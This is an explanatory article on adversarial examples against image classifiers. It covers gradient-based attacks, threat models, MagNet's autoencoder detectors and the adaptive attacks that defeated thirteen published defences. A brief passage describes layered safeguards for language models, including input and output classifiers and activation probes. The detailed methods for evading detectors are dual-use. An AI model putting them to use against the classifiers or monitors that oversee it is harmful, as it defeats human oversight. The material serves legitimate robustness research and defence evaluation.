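# Combining defences against adversarial examples: detectors, reformers and ensembles

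## Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The alteration to the picture is often too small for a person to notice. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers had fooled simple spam filters this way by 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective general method that also worked on neural networks.

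Many defences followed, and stronger attacks broke many of them. One response is to use several defences together. The best-known design, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), puts a detector and a reformer in front of the classifier. The detector rejects inputs that look unlike natural images, and the reformer redraws the remaining inputs to look more natural. Whether such a combination works depends heavily on how the attacker builds the altered input and what the attacker knows about the defence.

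### Classifiers and small changes

To a classifier, a greyscale image $x$ is a list of pixel intensities, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network does a long series of calculations on that list and ends with one number per class. These numbers are the logits, written $Z(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

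The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a class whose logit is 10 higher is about 22,000 times as probable.

The attacker starts from a natural image that the target classifier (the model being defended) labels correctly, and looks for a nearby image $x'$ that the classifier labels wrongly. Any wrong label will do in an untargeted attack, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label $t$ in advance. Meng and Chen add the condition that an adversarial example must not occur naturally, since otherwise every ordinary test photograph that the classifier mislabels would count as one.

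The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and moved every value in it up or down by 0.007, which on the network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then classified the photograph as a gibbon, although the change was invisible to the human eye. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

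"Nearby" needs a measure. The size of the change, called the distortion, is usually one of four norms of the difference $\delta = x' - x$. Two changes to a 28-by-28-pixel image show how far the norms can disagree:

| Norm | What it measures | All 784 pixels shifted by 0.1 | One pixel flipped from black to white |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $L_0$ | number of pixels changed | 784 | 1 |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
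| $L_2$ | Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 2.8 | 1 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 1 |

The faint haze over the whole image is the smaller change under $L_\infty$ but the larger one under the other three norms. No norm matches human perception exactly, so an attacker can choose whichever suits the purpose, and a defence that holds under one norm may fail under another.

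### The fast gradient sign method

Training a network means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

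The attacker uses one backward pass through the network to compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and keeps only the sign of each derivative. They then move every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss, so the $L_\infty$ distortion is at most $\epsilon$.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such tiny steps to networks behaving roughly like linear functions. In a weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, the method with $\epsilon = 0.25$ gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

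One big step assumes that the gradient at the original image still points the right way some distance off. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dropped that assumption by taking many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x'_k, y)\big)\Big\}$$

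The clipping keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid range of intensities. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step, on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested both methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The single-step method roughly halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest $\epsilon$, but accuracy then stayed at about that level until $\epsilon$ was large enough to make the pictures unrecognisable to humans too. The iterated method fooled the classifier more often, and with subtler changes, when $\epsilon$ was below about 48.

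### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Both gradient-sign methods fix a budget $\epsilon$ and do what damage they can within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The $L_2$ version of their attack solves

$$\text{minimise} \quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

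$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second compares the logit of the target class $t$ with the highest logit among the other classes, and falls as the target class catches up and overtakes. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Write $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and search over $w$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel automatically stays between 0 and 1.
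2. Pick a value for the constant $c$ and run gradient descent, for up to 10,000 steps in the original experiments.
3. Adjust $c$ by binary search and repeat. If $c$ is too small the closeness term dominates and the label never changes. If it is too large the search grabs at the wrong label and ends up further from the original than it had to.

The parameter $\kappa$, called the confidence, sets how far the target class's logit must lead the others before the second term stops improving. At $\kappa = 0$, this happens once the target logit equals the highest of the others, so the result lies at the boundary between two classes. At $\kappa = 20$, the search continues until the target logit leads by 20, which makes the target class almost 500 million times as probable as the next most probable class. A higher $\kappa$ usually requires more distortion. For an untargeted attack, the kind Meng and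 Chen used to test MagNet, $f$ compares the true class's logit with the highest of the others and favours inputs for which the true class's logit is lower.

Carlini and Wagner's attack was much stronger than earlier ones. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their attack succeeded against it every time.

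Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, tested MagNet against the elastic-net attack, a later variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that adds a penalty $\beta\|x'-x\|_1$ to the quantity above. The two attacks are the same when $\beta = 0$. After each descent step, the elastic-net attack resets any pixel that has changed by no more than $\beta$ to its original value and moves the others back toward theirs by $\beta$. This concentrates the change on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

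### Transferability

All of these attacks need the gradients of a network, but not necessarily the one under attack. An adversarial example built on one model often fools another, even one with a different design and different training data, a property called transferability. Carlini and Wagner measured it by training two MNIST classifiers on separate halves of the training set, attacking one and passing the results to the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$ and reached nearly 100% at about $\kappa = 20$, or at $\kappa = 40$ when the receiving network used defensive distillation. So an attacker who can't inspect a system can train a stand-in for it, called a surrogate, attack the surrogate with full access, and send the results to the original system. The surrogate can be a copy of the defence as well as of the classifier.

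Adversarial training is the main defence that changes the classifier itself. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though NIST notes that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Who knows what

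Transferability makes it hard to say what an attacker cannot do, so a claim about a defence means little unless it states what the attacker knows. Papers do not use the usual names for types of attacker consistently.

| Attacker | Knows the classifier's parameters? | Knows how the defence was designed and trained? | Knows the defence's parameters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious | Yes | No, or ignores it | No |
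| Black-box, in MagNet's sense | Yes | Left open | No |
| Grey-box | Yes | Yes | No |
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box, in the usual sense | No; can send queries at most | No | No |

The two black-box rows describe very different attackers. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one who has minimal knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) defines the term similarly. Meng and Chen assume throughout that the attacker knows everything about the target classifier, including its parameters and training procedure, but does not know the defence. This knowledge of the classifier makes their attacker stronger than the usual one. Their attacker is weaker in another respect, because someone who queries a deployed system can learn from the combined answers of the defence and the classifier.

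There is a second problem, inside the MagNet paper. Meng and Chen define a black-box attacker as one who doesn't know the defence's parameters, and a grey-box attacker as one who knows everything about the defence except its parameters. Read literally, every grey-box attacker is also a black-box attacker. (They announce "two scenarios" and then list three, which suggests that the grey-box case was a late addition.)

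The MagNet experiments show the difference between black-box and grey-box attacks more clearly than the paper's definitions do. The black-box tests ran published attacks against the bare classifier and then passed the resulting images to MagNet. These attacks took no account of a detector or a reformer. The grey-box test ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against the classifier with a reformer attached, while the defender chose at random which of eight reformers to use. In practice, the two settings differed in whether the attack made any use of the defence. Lu and colleagues therefore call the first setting "oblivious", which is a better term than "black-box".

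Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use a cleaner division. Their zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, their limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, and their perfect-knowledge attacker also knows its parameters. These correspond to oblivious, grey-box and white-box attackers, although the paper calls the limited-knowledge attack "black-box" in places. An attacker who knows more can always run the attack of one who knows less, so a defence that fails against an oblivious attacker also fails against the other two.

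The reverse does not hold, though many claims for defences have wrongly assumed that it does. Surviving an oblivious attack is weak evidence that a defence will survive an adaptive attack, which is designed with that defence in mind. Hiding the parameters doesn't limit an attacker to oblivious attacks either. A grey-box attacker can train a private copy of the defence and use it as the surrogate, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They recommend that anyone claiming grey-box security run this test.

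### Scoring a defence that may refuse to answer

The usual measure of a defence is its robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the system still handles correctly. An ordinary classifier handles an input correctly when it assigns the right label. A system with a detector can also refuse to answer, so evaluators have to decide how to count refusals.

Meng and Chen count it as a success. Under their rule,

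$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\text{attacked inputs rejected} + \text{attacked inputs given the right label}}{\text{all attacked inputs}}$$

This is reasonable if the aim is to stop the attacker from getting a wrong label accepted. But the formula includes no natural inputs, so it doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting them, and a detector that rejected every image would score 100%.

Meng and Chen separately report that adding MagNet lowered accuracy on natural images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They call the second drop small, but it raised the share of photographs the system mishandled from 9.4% to 13.2%, an increase of about two-fifths. The 13.2% includes both images that the detectors rejected and images that the reformer spoiled. How much this matters depends on how common attacks are.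 If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of natural images will reject about 100 of them for every attack it receives.

The rule also counts rejecting an adversarial image as a success when the classifier would have labelled it correctly anyway. The weakest attack in the MagNet tests left the undefended MNIST classifier 96.8% accurate, so nearly all of its images fall into this category. The problem is greater when the classifier is already robust. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained models classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and argues that a system should reject the inputs it is likely to get wrong, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

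Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter rule that puts both sides into one number. A system $f$ is robust on a natural image $x$ with label $y$ only if

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \text{reject}\} \ \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

Rejecting the untouched image now counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything scores zero. The condition covers every altered image within the allowed distance. These are too many to test individually, so experimenters run the best attacks they have and count the images for which none succeeds. This score is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might succeed on some of the images counted.

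## The argument for combining defences

The case for combining defences has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Every known defence, used alone, fails against some attack.
2. Different defences fail on different inputs, so one covers another's gap.
3. An attack that must defeat all of them at once costs the attacker more.
4. If the defender chooses the defence secretly, the attacker cannot aim at it.

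Therefore a combination of weak defences can be strong.

Meng and Chen rely on all four arguments. They point out that earlier defences failed. They use the detector for images that lie far from natural ones and the reformer for images that lie close to them. They also train several autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce natural images) and pick among them at random, so an attacker who can't predict the pick has to fool every one.

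Other combinations depend on fewer premises. A system that always runs the same three detectors, for example, doesn't depend on the fourth. Every design depends on the second, though. If all the defences failed on the same inputs, an attack on one would defeat the rest with no extra work, and it wouldn't matter which of them the defender had secretly chosen.

### How defensive distillation failed

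The first premise has the most evidence behind it, and defensive distillation is the standard case. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, added a constant $T$, called the temperature, to the softmax function:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The defender then proceeds as follows:

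1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. For an ambiguous digit these might be 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set $T$ back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to respond more smoothly to small changes, and their tests seemed to support this. On MNIST, the success rate of an attack that alters a few pixels at a time fell from 95% to 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The gradients that the attack follows shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

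The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained what had gone wrong with the tests. Training at $T = 100$ divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. Step 4 removes the division, so the softmax receives the enlarged logits directly. If one class leads by 500, the runner-up's probability is about $10^{-217}$, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, which is about $10^{-45}$. The computer rounds the probability to zero, and usually the gradient too, so the attack has no direction to follow even though the adversarial examples still exist.

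Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing gradients. With that repair and two minor changes, the old attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images and altered about 36 pixels in each. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels. The distilled network therefore looks slightly easier to fool, but they concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to that network.

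Their later and stronger attack works on the logits directly and needed no modification. Carlini and Wagner also used it to test whether temperature matters. As $T$ rose from 1 to 100, the older attack succeeded less and less often, while the distance to the nearest adversarial example the new attack found showed almost no trend (a correlation of −0.05). They conclude that distillation added "almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average $L_2$ distortion for a randomly chosen target class rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But a distortion of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by only about 1% of its range. Dividing the logits by $T$ does not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

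### Thirteen more defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. They took the defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, chose them to illustrate different ideas, and reported every one they had chosen. Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. The new attacks were simpler and mostly consisted of gradient descent on a better-chosen loss function.

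Three of the thirteen defences were ensembles of classifiers and four were detectors. Another, a classifier built on generative models, also had a detection step. The table shows the cases with both before and after figures, all on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | How it works | As first reported | Under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error Correcting Codes | Several classifiers each answer a different yes-or-no question about the image | 57% accurate | Under 5% accurate |
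| Ensemble Diversity | Several classifiers add up their probabilities, after training that makes them differ about the wrong classes | 48.4% accurate | 0% accurate |
| EMPIR | Three classifiers with different numerical precision vote | 13.5% accurate, at about three times the distortion | 1.5% accurate |
| The Odds are Odd | A detector adds noise to the image and checks how far the logits move | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
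| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, first version | A classifier picks the label and a detector for that class checks it | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, second version | Ten detectors, one per class, pick the label themselves | 55% robust accuracy | 37% |

In the last two rows, the detectors reject 5% of natural images, and an attack succeeds only if the system accepts the altered image and mislabels it.

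The three ensembles are the most direct evidence on the argument's conclusion, because they were already combinations. Each seemed strong largely because the attacks used to test it had not worked properly. The original evaluation of Ensemble Diversity used ten steps for its main attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and then ran 250 steps, which cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a second kind lowered it further.

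The warning sign for Error Correcting Codes was an accuracy of nearly 40% at an $L_\infty$ distortion of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no ten-class classifier could do much better than 10%. The defence passed each classifier's output through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Most of the robustness vanished once the attackers bypassed the chain.

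The attack that broke EMPIR was the crudest of the three. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the three networks and ran gradient descent on the average. They knew this was the wrong quantity to optimise, since an attacker only has to fool two of the three networks to defeat the majority vote, but it worked well enough that they didn't look for a better one.

They also found combinations that were weaker than one of their own parts. Designers often add adversarial training to a new defence, expecting the two to reinforce each other. k-Winners Take All makes the gradients jagged by keeping only the largest outputs in each layer and setting the others to zero. Its designers reported 50% accuracy with adversarial training. The new attack reduced that to 0.16%, although adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on a similar network. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs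 the image. The accuracy of its adversarially trained version fell to 32%.

The likely cause is that adversarial training is limited by the strength of the attack that generates its examples. If the added defence interferes with that attack, the network trains on weak examples and does not learn to resist strong ones. The four premises do not account for this, because they assume that adding a defence does not weaken the others.

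### What the first premise leaves open

Fourteen broken defences don't prove that every possible defence will break, and the premise doesn't imply that every defence is worthless. Several of the thirteen kept part of their robustness. ME-Net without adversarial training still classified 15% of attacked images correctly. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and attacked the bare classifier, they couldn't push its accuracy below 10%, apparently because training on damaged images had made the network itself somewhat more robust. They say they do not consider the underlying techniques to be without merit.

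NIST names three kinds of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, which allows a proof that no change below a certain $L_2$ size can alter the answer. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove similar guarantees about a particular network. All three fit the first premise as worded, because each still fails somewhere. Adversarially trained networks get many attacked images wrong, smoothing typically certifies only some images, and formal verification is hard to scale to large networks. But a designer with a fixed amount of computation could use it on one of these defences instead of combining several weak ones.

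The premise also gives no reason to expect the conclusion. If each defence fails on its own, people have a motive to try combining them, but whether the combinations work depends on the other three premises.

### Four ways to combine

*Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), includes a category called "ensembling defenses", which covers running several defences in parallel or in sequence. Its two examples are MagNet and PixelDefend, both of which pair a detector with a component that repairs images. Defences can also be combined by voting or random choice. The choice among these four methods affects both which adversarial examples get through and which legitimate inputs the system wrongly rejects.

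- In sequence, one component's output determines what the next one sees. A reformer may pass a cleaned image to the classifier, or a cheap detector may pass only suspicious inputs to an expensive one.
- In parallel, every detector examines the same input and any single alarm is enough to reject it.
- By vote, several classifiers or detectors give their answers and the majority decides.
- By random choice, the system draws one defence from a collection for each input or each session, and keeps the draw secret.

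If each detector can reject an input, running them in sequence gives the same result as running them in parallel. Sequence matters only when a component changes the input or determines what the next one examines. A single system can also mix the methods, as MagNet does by running its detectors in parallel, running its reformer and classifier in sequence, and using random choice in its grey-box version.

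Developers of large language models now make a similar argument for layers of safeguards against misuse. NIST's layers include training the model to resist misuse, testing it, screening inputs and outputs with separate detection systems, and monitoring users after release. NIST justifies the detection systems as "defense-in-depth", meaning extra assurance if another safeguard fails, but warns that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, planned four main layers, beginning with access controls, with each layer meant to catch misuse that had passed the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later design with two stages. A probe that reads Claude's internal activations screens every exchange, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, judges the exchanges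 that the first stage flags. Anthropic gives three reasons for this design: the probe and the classifier catch different things, the system adds only about 1% to the computation required, and it refuses fewer harmless requests because the second stage rechecks what the first flags.

### Three detectors with independent errors

Suppose that each of three detectors catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of natural inputs. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing one detector missed an attack tells you nothing about whether the others did. With any alarm rejecting, an attack passes only if all three miss it, and a natural input survives only if all three accept it:

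$$\text{attacks passing} = 0.3^3 = 2.7\%$$

$$\text{natural inputs rejected} = 1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%$$

Now suppose the opposite, that the detectors make exactly the same errors. The second and third add nothing, so 30% of attacks pass and the system rejects 1% of natural inputs. Real detectors will usually fall somewhere between the two cases. Under independence, the rule for combining the alarms makes a large difference:

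| Rule | Attacks passing | Natural inputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one alarm rejects | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Two of the three must agree | 21.6% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 65.7% | 0.0001% |
| One detector, drawn at random | 30% | 1% |

If the detectors make identical errors, the figures in all four rows are 30% and 1%. Choosing a detector at random does not improve the figures in either case. Any benefit must come through the fourth premise, because the attacker does not know which detector to prepare for.

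The first row overstates the benefit of combining detectors, because a single detector also catches more attacks when it is set to reject 3% of natural inputs instead of 1%. The combination should be compared with that stricter detector, and how many attacks the stricter detector catches depends on which detector it is. To keep the combination's false alarms at 1%, a designer has to make each of the three detectors more lenient.

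### An opponent who searches

The 2.7% figure comes from running the detectors on a fixed set of adversarial images. An attacker doesn't have to choose an image at random from that set. Any natural image has an enormous number of altered versions within the allowed distance, and the attacker needs only one that works.

An attacker who alters an image blindly, with each version having an independent 2.7% chance of passing all three detectors and fooling the classifier, would need 37 tries on average. Against one detector, with a 30% chance per try, the average is just over three. Combining the detectors therefore multiplies the average number of tries by about eleven, which supports the third premise. But the attacker has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, and making that many on a private copy of the system takes very little effort.

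A competent attacker won't guess blindly either. Write $G_i(x)$ for the set of altered images within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier mislabels and detector $i$ accepts. Against accidents, the defender wants the shared gap

$$G_1(x) \cap G_2(x) \cap G_3(x)$$

to be small. Against someone who searches, it has to be empty, or so well hidden that no practical search will find it. Independence makes the overlap small compared with each set, and says nothing about whether it is empty. If the attacker can compute how each detector's score changes with each pixel, gradient descent can lead toward the overlap however little room it takes up.

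Two of the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues broke show this. The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift abnormally. Its score rises if the predicted label is unstable under noise or if the classifier is more confident than it would be on a natural image. This worked well against the standard attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, in its usual form, stops just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the label. Attacks that push the loss as high as possible produce images that the classifier labels with suspiciously high confidence. Each kind of attack passed one check and failed the other, much as the second premise predicts.

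Tramèr and colleagues then picked a natural image from a different class and altered the original image until its logits matched those of the other image. The resulting images were about as stable and confident as natural ones. They always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the defence that combined ten sources of noise caught only 10%, because its checks had to be more lenient to keep the false-alarm rate the same. When the attackers also averaged over the noise while altering the image, the detection rate fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector flagged natural images.

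The second detector, from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, used two tests that pull in opposite directions. One rejects images whose predicted probabilities change under noise, which catches those too near a class boundary. The other counts how many steps an attack needs to change the label, and rejects images that need too many, which catches those too far from a boundary. An image that moves away from one alarm moves toward the other, so the pair looks hard to beat. Tramèr and colleagues made a confidently misclassified image $x'$ and looked along the line between it and the original:

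$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

If a point on the line passed the noise test but lay too far from the boundary, they moved it closer. If it lay too near, they moved it back. If it failed both tests, they started again with a new $x'$. This simple bisection found images that passed both tests and reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without ever setting off the detector.

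## Detectors: flagging inputs that do not look natural

A detector can learn what attacks look like, or learn what natural images look like and reject everything else. Learning from attacks requires adversarial examples, and the defender has to guess which attacks will come. MagNet's detectors learn from natural images alone.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, built a detector that learns from attacks. It is a small neural network that branches off the classifier partway through and reads the classifier's internal activations instead of the pixels. They trained it as follows:

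1. Train the classifier on natural images as usual.
2. Run one chosen attack on every training image, which doubles the dataset.
3. Freeze the classifier's parameters.
4. Train the branch to output a probability near 0 for natural images and near 1 for attacked ones.

On CIFAR-10, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. People could see no difference between the natural and adversarial images. Half the test images were natural, so guessing would score 50%.

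The detector did less well on attacks it had not trained on. In a test with ten classes of ImageNet photographs, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method scored 89% on that attack, 66% on an iterated attack that limits the $L_2$ distortion, and 61% on an $L_2$ version of DeepFool, an attack that steps repeatedly toward the nearest class boundary. A detector trained on a stronger attack, the $L_\infty$ version of DeepFool, generalised better and scored at least 81% on all five attacks in the test. Detectors trained on large changes did poorly on small ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same weakness in a similar detector. After training on the fast gradient sign method, that detector also missed an attack that alters only a few pixels.

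Metzen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows the detector. This attacker looks for an image $x'$ that maximises

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x', y) + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}}(x', 1)$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$. The second is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial", which is large when the detector classifies the image as natural. The constant $\sigma$ sets the balance between them. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's to near chance. Training the detector against this same attack brought its accuracy back above 70% for every $\sigma$ tested.

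### Reconstruction error

Meng and Chen assume that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, called the data manifold, and that adversarial examples mostly lie off it. Their first detector estimates how far an image is from that region. It uses an autoencoder, a network made of an encoder $e$, which turns the image into a hidden representation, and a decoder $d$, which turns the representation back into an image. Writing $ae(x) = d(e(x))$, training on $N$ natural images minimises

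$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - ae(x_i)\|_2^2$$

(Meng and Chen call this the mean squared error, but their printed formula leaves out the square.) The network gets practice only on natural images, so it should reproduce those well and other images less well. The detector's score is the reconstruction error:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

A network that copied its input would have zero error on every image, so it could not detect anything. Designers often prevent copying by making the hidden representation smaller than the image. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no such bottleneck, since its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image. Meng and Chen instead added random noise to the training images and trained the network to return the clean versions.

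The choice of $p$ affects which errors stand out. Suppose the autoencoder gets every pixel of a 784-pixel image wrong by 0.01, or gets eight pixels wrong by 0.98 and the rest exactly right. The $L_1$ error is 7.84 in both cases, but the $L_2$ error is 0.28 in the first and 2.77 in the second, so an $L_2$ detector is much more sensitive to a few large errors. For the same $L_2$ error, faint errors spread over the whole image give a much larger $L_1$ error, so an $L_1$ detector is better at detecting them. MagNet uses one detector of each type on MNIST. However, $E(x)$ only loosely matches the attacker's distortion, because it measures everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce, including its ordinary mistakes on natural images.

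### Setting the threshold

The detector rejects an image if $E(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Meng and Chen first decide what share of natural images they are willing to reject by mistake, then find $t$ from a validation set of 5,000 natural images kept out of training. On MNIST they allowed each detector a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or five validation images, so the threshold is the sixth-largest reconstruction error. They write that they choose the highest threshold that meets the limit, but they must mean the lowest, because an infinitely high threshold would also meet the limit but reject nothing.

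Five images give only a rough estimate, so the true false-positive rate at such a threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.2%.

On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen allowed one reconstruction-error detector to reject 0.5% of natural validation images, and each of two detectors of the type described below to reject 1%. An image is rejected if any detector flags it, so the three together should reject at most 2.5% of natural images. MagNet reduced accuracy on natural images by 3.8 percentage points. If the validation rates carried over to the test images, the reformer must have caused at least 1.3 points of that drop.

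This procedure uses no adversarial examples. It controls how many legitimate inputs the system rejects, provided they resemble the validation set, but does not establish how many attacks the detector will catch.

### Comparing the classifier's two answers

A change can be small enough to leave the reconstruction error looking normal and still have a large effect on the classifier. MagNet's second detector therefore runs the classifier twice, on the image and on its reconstruction. If the image is natural, the two should be almost the same and so should the classifier's output. Let $P$ be the probabilities for $x$, $Q$ the probabilities for $ae(x)$, and $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ their average. The detector computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

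$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when no class has a non-zero probability in both.

The formula misses a lot when used directly. Suppose a two-class classifier gives logits of (40, 10) for an image and (25, 15) for its reconstruction. The first class's lead falls from 30 to 10, which is suspicious, but the softmax gives that class more than 99.99% both times, so the divergence is only 0.000016. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, as in defensive distillation. At $T = 10$, the first class gets 95% for the image and 73% for the reconstruction, and the divergence rises to about 0.05.

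A higher temperature isn't always better, because it eventually flattens both outputs until they look alike. The best value depends on how large the leads are:

| Lead on the image | Lead on the reconstruction | Divergence at $T=1$ | At $T=10$ | At $T=40$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 | 0.000016 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 60 | about $3 \times 10^{-27}$ | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

This fits Meng and Chen's tests, in which the lower temperature did better on Carlini-Wagner examples made with low confidence and the higher one on those made with high confidence. They used one detector at $T = 10$ and another at $T = 40$ on CIFAR-10, but left this type of detector out on MNIST, where reconstruction error was enough.

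In both rows of the table, the classifier picks the same class for the image and its reconstruction, so a detector that compared only labels would flag neither row. The detector fails on images where reconstruction barely changes the top class's lead over the others. An attacker who has the autoencoder can search for such images by gradient descent, since the autoencoder and the classifier are both differentiable.

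### The ten-detector study

Carlini and Wagner studied attackers of this sort in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They took ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject, including the one by Metzen and colleagues but not MagNet. Three use an extra neural network. Three use principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along the directions in which it varies most. Two apply other statistical tests, and the last two blur the image or add randomness to the classifier.

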